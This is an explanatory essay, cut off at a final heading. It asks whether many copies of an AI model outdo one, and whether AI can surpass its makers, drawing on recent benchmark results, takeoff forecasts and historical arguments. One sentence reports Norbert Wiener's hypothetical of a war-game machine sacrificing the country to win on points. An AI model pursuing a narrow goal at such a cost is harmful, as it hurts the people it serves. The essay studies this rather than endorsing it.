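A hundred copies of a model can finish a hundred separate jobs in roughly the time one copy takes to finish one. Counting agents as equivalent to full-time workers assumes that the work consists of separate jobs like these. It is less clear whether a hundred copies can solve a problem that one copy can't. The answer affects whether AI systems could surpass their makers, because many systems that are only competent individually might together outdo the experts who built them.

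### Trying the same problem many times

The simplest way to use many copies on one problem is to let each of them try it separately. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 1%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. With p = one in a million, it takes about 693,000 attempts to reach an even chance of at least one success, and if p is 0, more attempts don't help.

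A better model can replace many copies. Raising the chance that a single attempt succeeds from one in a million to 1% cuts the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success from about 693,000 to 69.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it will solve only about 43% of the set, and it will never solve more than half, however many attempts it makes.

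Someone also has to recognise the correct answer. If only one attempt in a million is correct, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers will pass about 10,000 wrong answers for every right one. Computers can check formal proofs almost perfectly, but there is no such test for a business strategy. Copies can take a majority vote, but that fails when most of them make the same mistake.

### Sixty-eight open problems

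Mathematics meets the second condition well, and Epoch AI has tested repeated attempts on real research problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a trial in which five models each tried every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

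A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which brought its total to five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
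| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If its chance had been 7% on every problem, its successes would have been spread over about 13 problems instead of five. So its chance was high on a few problems and very low, or zero, on most of the others. Suppose the unsolved problems all had the same chance of being solved per attempt. If that chance were 1.7%, 172 failures in a row would be barely plausible, and 40 attempts would give an even chance of solving any one problem. At an average of about $1,150 per attempt, that would cost about $46,000 per problem. If the chance per attempt were one in a million, it would cost about $800 million.

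The three problems that Astra solved only in the later attempts each cost more than $300 to solve. Attempts with the original budget would have run out of money before solving them, so longer attempts may have helped more than additional ones.

The results probably understate Astra's mathematical ability because it had to use Lean. When an OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary text but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it used a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

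By 29 October, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions found with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of the success comes from a better model and how much from more attempts.

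### Copies can share the same blind spots

Separate attempts are less useful if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this a severe limitation of current systems, because the biases of different copies of a model are highly correlated. He writes that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

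A standard formula from statistics shows how much correlation can cost. Suppose N copies each estimate some quantity, such as next year's oil price, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.1, a hundred copies are equivalent to about nine independent estimators, and a million are equivalent to about ten. With r = 0.5, any number of copies is equivalent to fewer than two.

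Trammell doesn't measure how strongly the errors are correlated. He expects developers to reduce the problem eventually, since neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. Teams of AI systems might then think more diversely than teams of people. A company could also mix models from several developers, but this would help only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

### Agents that work together

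Copies can divide up a problem, share partial results and check each other's work. Several experiments in 2026 compared copies that worked together in this way with copies that worked separately.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared separate agents with teams of ten on 12 tasks. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and teams scored 27% higher on average. With only ten agents, a single team scored 10% higher. Teams helped most on tasks where separate agents rarely succeeded. On one such task, Carleson Formalization, the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

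Putting all 100 agents into one team worked badly. On all four tasks tested, the score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100. On two of them, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that each worked alone. Ten teams of ten did 8% to 30% better than the single large team, possibly because a mistake can spread through a whole team but not from one team to another.

Teams also tend to use more computing than a single agent, which might explain some of their advantage. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A single agent could keep revising its answer until it had cost as much as the team. This improved its results on most tasks, but the team still did better on three of the four.

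Large teams seemed less efficient in a physics experiment. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), groups of 5, 18 and 48 agents worked on two theoretical models of an exotic material. The groups of 48 used 936 to 979 million tokens each, while two isolated agents used 70 to 143 million combined. The larger groups got better final results sooner. But on one of the models, when a group of 48 had used as many tokens as the two isolated agents, its best score was 1.4, compared with their 2.4. Groups of five did at least as well per token as isolated agents.

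Much depends on whether the task can be divided. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams of agents did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents can study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. Teams did 70% worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, a planning task whose steps follow one another.

The benefit of adding agents also depends on how long they have to work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mostly saved time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, similarly said he had no evidence that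 the company needed all 10,000 agents it used for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

By contrast, a study by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, which Understanding AI also describes, found that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time. A team also completed one task that no single agent did. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

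### Naam's case against very large numbers

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly helps a group get through many problems faster, and does much less to raise its intelligence, by which he means the difficulty of the problems it can solve. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase brings the same gain, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps only as much as going from one to ten.

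The formula for repeated attempts shows how such returns can arise. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems that a model solves in 10% of attempts, ten that it solves in 1%, ten in 0.1%, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve about ten more problems.

Naam extends the curves from 100 agents to a billion and divides each curve's total gain by its gain from one agent to ten. A logarithmic curve reaches 9 on this scale, because going from one agent to a billion takes nine tenfold increases. A curve that grew with the square root of the number of agents would reach about 15,000, and one that grew in proportion to the number of agents would reach about 110 million.

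This extrapolation covers a factor of ten million, so its result depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Some of the flattening in experiments may also come from the tests themselves. In the experiment that included teams of ten, both teams of 50 got the maximum score on one task, so more agents could not have improved the result. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like.

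He also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That is a very small increase if the tokens were meant to produce more experiments. But experiments use a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips may explain it better than any weakness in the agents.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published a few weeks earlier, Naam estimated that the process by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI. A breakthrough in how well agents divide up hard problems would undermine his case about large numbers of agents. He also predicted the results of a natural experiment in data that Anthropic had just released, and he treats the outcome as a test of his view.

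### What forecasts assume about extra researchers

Forecasters think the number of agents matters most in AI research, because agents that make AI software more efficient allow the same chips to run more agents. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. According to Naam, their illustrative model assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. He says a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

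Economists often assume that the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work. Chan and colleagues' figure corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. Toby Ord puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to the usual estimates for human teams.

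Ord estimates that 100 agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one, and a million would work 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast. The million agents would use between 60 and 1,000 times as many agent-hours per result as one agent would.

Ord measures how quickly a group finishes and Naam measures how hard a problem it can solve, so their figures are compatible. In AI research, speed may be enough to produce more intelligent systems. Understanding AI points out that when agents run experiments faster, the next model becomes more intelligent, even though the agents themselves do not. Brown doubts that such agents will make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he thinks a threefold speedup is possible.

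Even a λ of 0.5 implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments also include steps that have to wait for earlier ones. And a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and can combine what they learn.

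Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research, because copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people. He thinks progress after that depends on how fast the methods for dividing and combining work improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If they fall somewhat behind, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If they fall far behind, progress may settle at a higher growth rate without accelerating further.

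Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping.

### When the number of chips stays the same

Even agents that divide their work perfectly need chips for their experiments, and running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much a fixed supply of computing power would hold back an unlimited number of AI researchers.

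It uses a constant-elasticity formula, which economists normally apply to workers and machines:

speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight given to computing. If K and L both start at 1, so does the speed. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits the speed, however much of the other is added.

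If ρ = −0.2, the two inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5) and K stays at 1, then L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the expression in brackets approaches 0.5. The speed therefore approaches 0.5^−5 = 32, so even with unlimited AI researchers, software would improve only about 30 times as fast as it does now. Progress would be 6 times as fast with a hundred times as much labour, and 24 times as fast with a million times as much.

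The ceiling changes greatly with ρ:

| ρ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no limit |

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI says that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, but that labour and capital limit each other in other parts of the economy. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concludes that with a value like that, an acceleration driven only by software would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

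The Forethought paper argues that ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing data cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. If AI took over research, labour could multiply many thousands of times, far outside the range in which anyone has tested the formula. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker limits, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks.

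Another argument is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number would stay fixed. The paper replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is a good reply, although the number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for some of the loss.

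The paper also argues that the ceilings implied by economic data are too low to be believable. After talking to AI researchers, its author finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. The superhuman researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. They might also find a way to improve AI that needs few experiments, and one such way would be enough. This argument is informed guesswork, and the paper accepts that a sceptic could simply insist on a low ceiling.

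Another of its reasons is that economic data describe what happens when firms add workers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. This supports improving the copies more than it supports adding to their number.

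For moderate increases in labour, the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes a limited difference. A thousandfold increase makes progress about 10 times as fast with ρ at −0.2, and about 32 times as fast with ρ at 0. For a millionfold increase, the figures are 24 and 1,000. The paper concludes that a shortage of computing power would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. It gives a 10–40% chance that, in less than a year, better software alone will improve AI training as much as 100,000 times more computing power would.

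## Can anything be more capable than whoever made it?

Forecasts in which AI improves AI assume that a designer can build something more capable than itself. People already build cranes that lift more than they can and calculators that are better at arithmetic, so the premise that nothing can surpass its maker has to be about intelligence, which many people feel a maker can pass on but not increase. *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, a post on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, traces this feeling to the things people usually make in their own image, such as puppets that can't breathe and statues that can't reproduce. Philosophers and engineers have tried several ways of turning the feeling into an argument.

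### A cause must contain its effect

The oldest version comes from René Descartes, who claims in the third of his *Meditations* (1641) that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. His example is that only something with at least the same degree of perfection as heat can make a cold object hot. He uses the principle to argue for God's existence. He finds in himself the idea of an infinite being, judges that he is not great enough to have produced it, and concludes that an infinite being must have put it there.

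Descartes's principle that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect does not easily support a claim about intelligence. When Thomas Hobbes asked whether reality comes in degrees, Descartes answered that a substance has more reality than a property, and an infinite substance more than a finite one. A dull mind and a brilliant one are both finite substances, so they have equal reality on this scale, and the principle does not rule out the dull mind making the brilliant one.

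Descartes comes closer to the maker premise in *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), where he considers someone who has in mind the idea of a very intricate machine. He says the person must have seen such a machine, studied mechanics closely, or been ingenious enough to invent it. But his argument is about an idea that someone already has in full, and nobody at an AI company has ever had all of a model's parameters in mind.

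The second set of objections to the *Meditations* challenged Descartes's principle that an effect can't be more perfect than its cause. It gave the example of flies and plants, which people then believed the lifeless sun, rain and earth could produce. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, or that if they do, the sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause.

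The second half of that reply can save the principle from any counterexample, because one can always add something to the cause. But then the principle no longer rules out an AI that is more capable than its developers. The whole cause of a trained model includes the developers, the chips, the electricity and much of what people have written. All of that together may well contain as much as the model does, even if the model exceeds the developers.

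### Evolution and von Neumann's threshold

Natural selection, which biologists have since discovered, is a better example than the flies. It has no intelligence. Organisms vary at random, some leave more offspring than others, and the traits of the successful ones become common. Over about four billion years, this process produced human brains.

Before Darwin, people usually explained anything so intricate as the work of a still greater designer. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) compares living things to a watch, whose mechanism implies a watchmaker. According to *Animals and Machines*, a history of such comparisons, Paley even considered a watch that could reproduce itself. Kelly notes on The Technium that some people still avoid the paradox by saying that intelligence was in the universe from the start. He adds, with regret, that this view won't help anyone program an AI.

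Evolution proves that something without intelligence can produce intelligence. It doesn't show how difficult that is, because evolution had a whole planet to work with and nobody could be around to observe the planets where it failed. But engineers can do things that evolution can't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that natural selection never gave animals steel bones or wheels. No series of small, useful changes leads to them, whereas an engineer can design them directly.

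The mathematician John von Neumann asked in lectures in 1948 and 1949 how a machine could build another one at least as complicated as itself. One would expect something to get lost, since the builder needs a full description of the new machine and also the equipment to carry it out. He proposed a machine with three parts and a stored description:

- A constructor reads the description and builds whatever it describes.
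- A copier duplicates the description without interpreting it.
- A controller runs the other two and puts the copied description into the new machine.

If the description covers these three parts, the machine builds a complete working copy of itself. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself. The description can also include another device, which the machine then builds too. A random change to that part of the description produces a different device, and later generations inherit the change.

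Von Neumann concluded that machines above a critical level of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones. He could not say exactly where that level was or define complexity precisely, and he was not measuring intelligence. But his design does refute the belief that a made thing must always be simpler than its maker.

Kelly suspects that minds have a threshold too. A frog could not design a better mind, and a chimpanzee probably couldn't either. He sees no proof that people are above the threshold, and calls the evidence so far "negative and bleak", with IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as the one promising sign. He wrote this before the current generation of AI, so the evidence has changed, but he is right that being able to imagine a greater mind doesn't show that we can build one.

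### Can a machine do only what its programmer can?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Computers still carry out their programs. But to conclude from this that a machine can't be more capable than its maker, one has to assume that people can order a machine to do only what they could do themselves, or that they can foresee the result.

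Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people took her to mean that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what others taught them. To those who said a machine can never surprise us, he answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the objection depended on the false belief that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. In chess, for example, the rules determine which first move is best, and millions of people know the rules, but nobody knows the best first move.

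Turing also suggested a way to build a machine that its programmers could not have specified in full. He guessed that writing a program with the abilities of an adult would take about 60 people 50 years. He thought it might be quicker to imitate a child's mind and then educate it, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. He also compared minds to nuclear reactors. He thought most human minds produce less than one idea for each one they receive, but in a few, as in a reactor above the critical size, one idea sets off many more. He asked whether a machine could be like that.

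A machine soon put Lovelace's remark to a practical test. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had predicted that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program, though a sufficiently annoyed designer could always weaken it. The first well-known case was in draughts (checkers), where Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that learned from experience. It judged a position by adding up a list of features, each multiplied by a weight:

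score = weight 1 × pieces gained + weight 2 × mobility + …

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explains how a draughts-playing machine can improve. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of past games, works out which weights best fit the games won and lost, and uses those weights when it resumes play. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines were clearly better at draughts than their programmers. They were still clumsy in endgames because they used the same strategy throughout the game. Wiener concluded that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

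Samuel objected in the same journal four months later. He claimed that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. Samuel had himself reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better draughts than the person who wrote its program, although his later claim sounds like a defence of the maker premise.

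The two men agreed about machines' ability but disagreed about their intentions. Samuel held that any aims a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer gave it. Wiener worried that a fast machine could carry out its instructions to a disastrous end before anyone understood what it was doing. For example, a machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points.

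Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Commenting on an earlier Wiener paper in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) describes Wiener's later concern with automation as almost paranoid. But he also criticises Wiener for assuming in 1952 that tasks difficult for computers were impossible for them.

The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true of Samuel's draughts program if the games it played count as something put in. Samuel supplied the features and the method for adjusting their weights. The values of the weights came from the games, and those values made the program a better player than he was.

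### Ashby's selection amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby considered the general question in a 1952 paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He answered yes, provided the machine can use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then the person together with the environment the machine learns from.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) explains where the additional ability comes from. He treats solving a problem as selecting an answer from all the possible ones. Producing the possibilities takes no intelligence. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, picking out this equation takes about 73 binary choices. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce it in code more than 100,000 times a second. A child doodling at random might also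 write it down, but might just as easily write that the sum is 2, which a mathematician would rule out.

Ashby then takes up the argument that a designer decides what the device will select, so "it can do no more than he can". He compares this to an argument a medieval engineer might have made, that no machine could ever amplify human strength because no arrangement of levers and pulleys puts out more work than its operator puts in. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can drive a whole factory without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

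Selection can work in the same two stages. In Ashby's example, someone who knows two plumbers decides which one to telephone, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Similarly, a designer can choose a test that the answer must pass and have a machine apply it to far more candidates than any person could examine.

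Ashby had built a small machine that did this, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle, and it counted as stable only when all four needles stayed near the centre. Whenever any needle strayed, the machine replaced its internal settings with others from a random list of about 300,000 and tried again. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would work.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* applies the idea to chess. A program can't play better than its programmer if the programmer writes down every good move, but it can if it examines more alternatives than the programmer could and remembers better what has worked. Lovelace's remark, if read as a limit on ability, applies only to the program whose moves were all written down for it.

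### What information theory limits

Ashby measured selection in bits, and a defender of the maker premise can answer him in the same terms. According to two well-known theorems, processing can't create information, so a machine that gets everything from its makers may seem unable to know more than they do.

The data-processing inequality is about a chain in which Z depends on X only through Y:

if X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

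The mutual information, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Suppose X is the result of a coin toss, Y is a blurred photograph of the coin, and Z is a computer's sharpened version of the photograph. If the photograph holds no trace of which side was up, no program can recover the result from it. Nor can any intelligence deduce a randomly chosen 40-bit password that it knows nothing about. Each guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right, however intelligent the guesser is.

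The inequality doesn't bound an AI by its developers. For that, Y would have to be what the developers know, and facts about the world would have to reach the AI only through them. But the AI also learns facts from its training data, most of which the developers haven't read. Reading everything that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro would take a person about 150,000 years without sleep.

A much simpler learner shows the same thing. MIRI uses a rule that goes back to the eighteenth century for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the chance that the next toss is heads is:

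(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to 151 ÷ 227, or about two-thirds. Someone can program the rule without knowing anything about the coin. As the inequality requires, the prediction contains no more information about the coin than the 225 tosses did, but it contains more than the programmer had.

The inequality also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract information. The product of two very large prime numbers determines both of them, so in this technical sense it contains all the information about them. Finding them could still take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. A machine that finds them adds no information, but it does something its designer could not do.

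The second theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given output. Apart from small terms that depend on the computer and the way one encodes things:

K(output) ≤ length of the program + length of its input

So a 1,000-bit program with no input can't print any particular string of a million random bits. In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin used this idea to show a related limit on mathematics, that a set of axioms can't prove that any particular string has a complexity much greater than that of the axioms. A more intelligent program can't get round these limits.

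### A short program that plays perfectly

Complexity in this sense is not the same as ability, and noughts and crosses shows the difference. Wiener mentions it as a game with a complete theory, because a player can consider every possibility. A program can do this in three steps:

1. Follow every legal line of play to its end, and give the final position +1 if crosses has won, −1 if noughts has won and 0 for a draw.
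2. Work backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value it can lead to if crosses is to move, and the lowest if noughts is.
3. In the actual game, choose a move that leads to the best value for the side the program is playing.

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and a computer can go through them all in moments. A program that does this takes a few dozen lines and never loses. Its author needs to know only the rules and how to compare results, and may well lose to it. A complete list of the best move in every position has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it is, because this short program can print it.

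A slightly longer program, with the rules of chess in place of the others, would also play perfectly if it had enough time. But chess has around 10^44 possible positions, and checking that many at a billion a second would take more than 10^27 years. The program can't play perfect chess because it lacks the computing time, not because it is short, and the Kolmogorov bound doesn't account for computing time.

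The bound hardly constrains a trained model, because the input includes the training text as well as the developers' program, which may be short. V4-Pro's training text comes to something like 100 terabytes, more than a hundred times the size of its parameters at four bits each, so the bound would allow every bit of those parameters to come from the text.

### Does search find only what already exists?

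A more philosophical objection is that AI only searches, and a search can return only answers already in the space it searches. A theorem-proving program, for example, can't prove a falsehood and has to work with the axioms it is given.

This is equally true of people. Every proof and every poem already exists, in the same sense, among all possible strings of symbols. With 50 possible symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings a thousand symbols long. We still give a mathematician credit for finding the few that prove something.

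Ashby admits that blind search is useless for most hard problems. He estimates that it would take nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves in a chess position with ten pieces on each side by trying every combination at a million a second. But many problems have parts that can be solved separately. He imagines a problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each. Trying every combination would take 100^1,000 trials. If each part can be chosen independently, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Most real problems lie between these extremes, and an intelligent searcher finds and uses whatever structure there is.

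The objection is stronger when the designer has chosen a narrow space. Samuel's program could not play chess or judge whether draughts was worth playing. If the designer leaves the right answer out of the space, the machine can't find it. But designers can choose a very wide space. A system that writes text and computer programs can in principle produce any method that a person could write down. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to how many levels of its own strategy a machine could learn to revise, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

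There may be questions that no search can answer, perhaps because they have no answer or because nobody has thought to ask them. On those questions, neither people nor machines have an advantage.

A mathematical version of the objection uses the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answers that almost all of those problems have no pattern, whereas the real world does. In a world where coins can be biased, a rule that predicts tosses from the share of heads so far soon does about as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. A person can also spot a strict alternation of heads and tails, which the rule would treat as a fair coin. So one method can be more general than another in the real world, and the theorem gives no reason to think human methods are the most general.

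### Chollet's argument from experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher to whom MIRI was replying, also argued from history. In a 2017 essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he wrote that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He concluded that a single brain can't do it in a lifetime.

A forum reply, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem, such as building an aeroplane in 1900. Most of the billions of trials also weren't real attempts, because very few people have ever tried to design an intelligence, and nobody had an electronic computer to try it with before the 1940s.

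Even if Chollet is right about single brains, his claim does little to support the maker premise, because it takes thousands of people to build an AI model, using chips, software and mathematics from many thousands more. Chollet himself emphasises this collective effort. According to Crivello's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he believes that intelligence already improves itself at the level of civilisation, at a roughly linear pace. His essay also refers to superhuman AIs that people will develop together over centuries. But he denies that one of those AIs could then design a better one by itself and set off an intelligence explosion.

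That argument is about speed, and it has weaknesses. Crivello thinks civilisation's progress has already been exponential. MIRI points to Go, where each generation of human masters learned from the one before, yet AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them all after three days of self-play. MIRI sees no sharp line between Go and more general problems, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of life. Chollet's view also doesn't rule out that a large group of copies could design something one copy couldn't.

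### Extending a method that works

None of these arguments shows that a maker can't be surpassed, but refuting them doesn't show that people will build something more intelligent than themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a positive argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It starts from the assumption that people will one day build an AI of human-level intelligence:

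1. They will have built it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce a system more intelligent than any human.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Having children is a method of producing human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend it by trying harder. Copying a particular brain into a computer might not be extendible either, if the people who did it had no idea how the brain worked. Chalmers thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. They don't have to understand the resulting intelligence, just as Samuel didn't have to know the right weights.

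Chalmers goes on to argue that a system more intelligent than people could design a better one, which could design a better one still, eventually producing systems far more intelligent than us. This requires each system to be able to design a better one, and he allows that diminishing returns might stop the process. Even if the process stops after the first step, the premise that nothing can be more capable than its maker is false.

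If machine learning can reach human level, it would be a strange coincidence if it stopped there, unless something in the method tied it to that level. Imitation could do that, because language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and a perfect imitation of a person would be no more capable than the person.

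## How can a model trained on human work outperform the people it learned from?

A language model learns from text written by millions of people, who know different things and make different mistakes. A model that combines their work can do better than any one of them. Developers also use training methods that reward results instead of resemblance to human text. These methods can improve a model further.

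### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose 11 advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which happens 75% of the time. With 101 advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if all the advisers make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many there are.

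A language model can get the same benefit from the people who wrote its training text. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and training moves these probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. If 60% of chess players make the right move in some position and the rest make various blunders, a well-trained model will give the right move a probability of about 60%. A program that picks moves at random according to these probabilities will blunder about as often as the players did.

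The program can instead favour the most probable output. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it does so:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first rises to 66% at T = 0.5 and to more than 99% at T = 0.1. When T is close to zero, the program almost always plays the move that the largest group of players would have chosen, as if they had voted on it.

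In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word for cases where a model trained to imitate experts performs better than the best of them. They prove that this can't happen at a sampling temperature of 1 if every expert contributes equally to every kind of question, because the model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. At temperatures close to zero, the model outperforms the best expert whenever the most probable answers score better overall than that expert does.

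A model can outperform the experts it learned from even if they are good at different things. Suppose four players each find the best move in a different quarter of all positions and pick at random from 20 legal moves in the rest. Each player finds the best move about 29% of the time. In any given position, one player always picks the best move and the other three pick at random, so averaged across the four players, the best move has a probability of about 29% and every other move about 4%. A model that had learned these probabilities would play perfectly at a low temperature.

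### Learning chess from weak players

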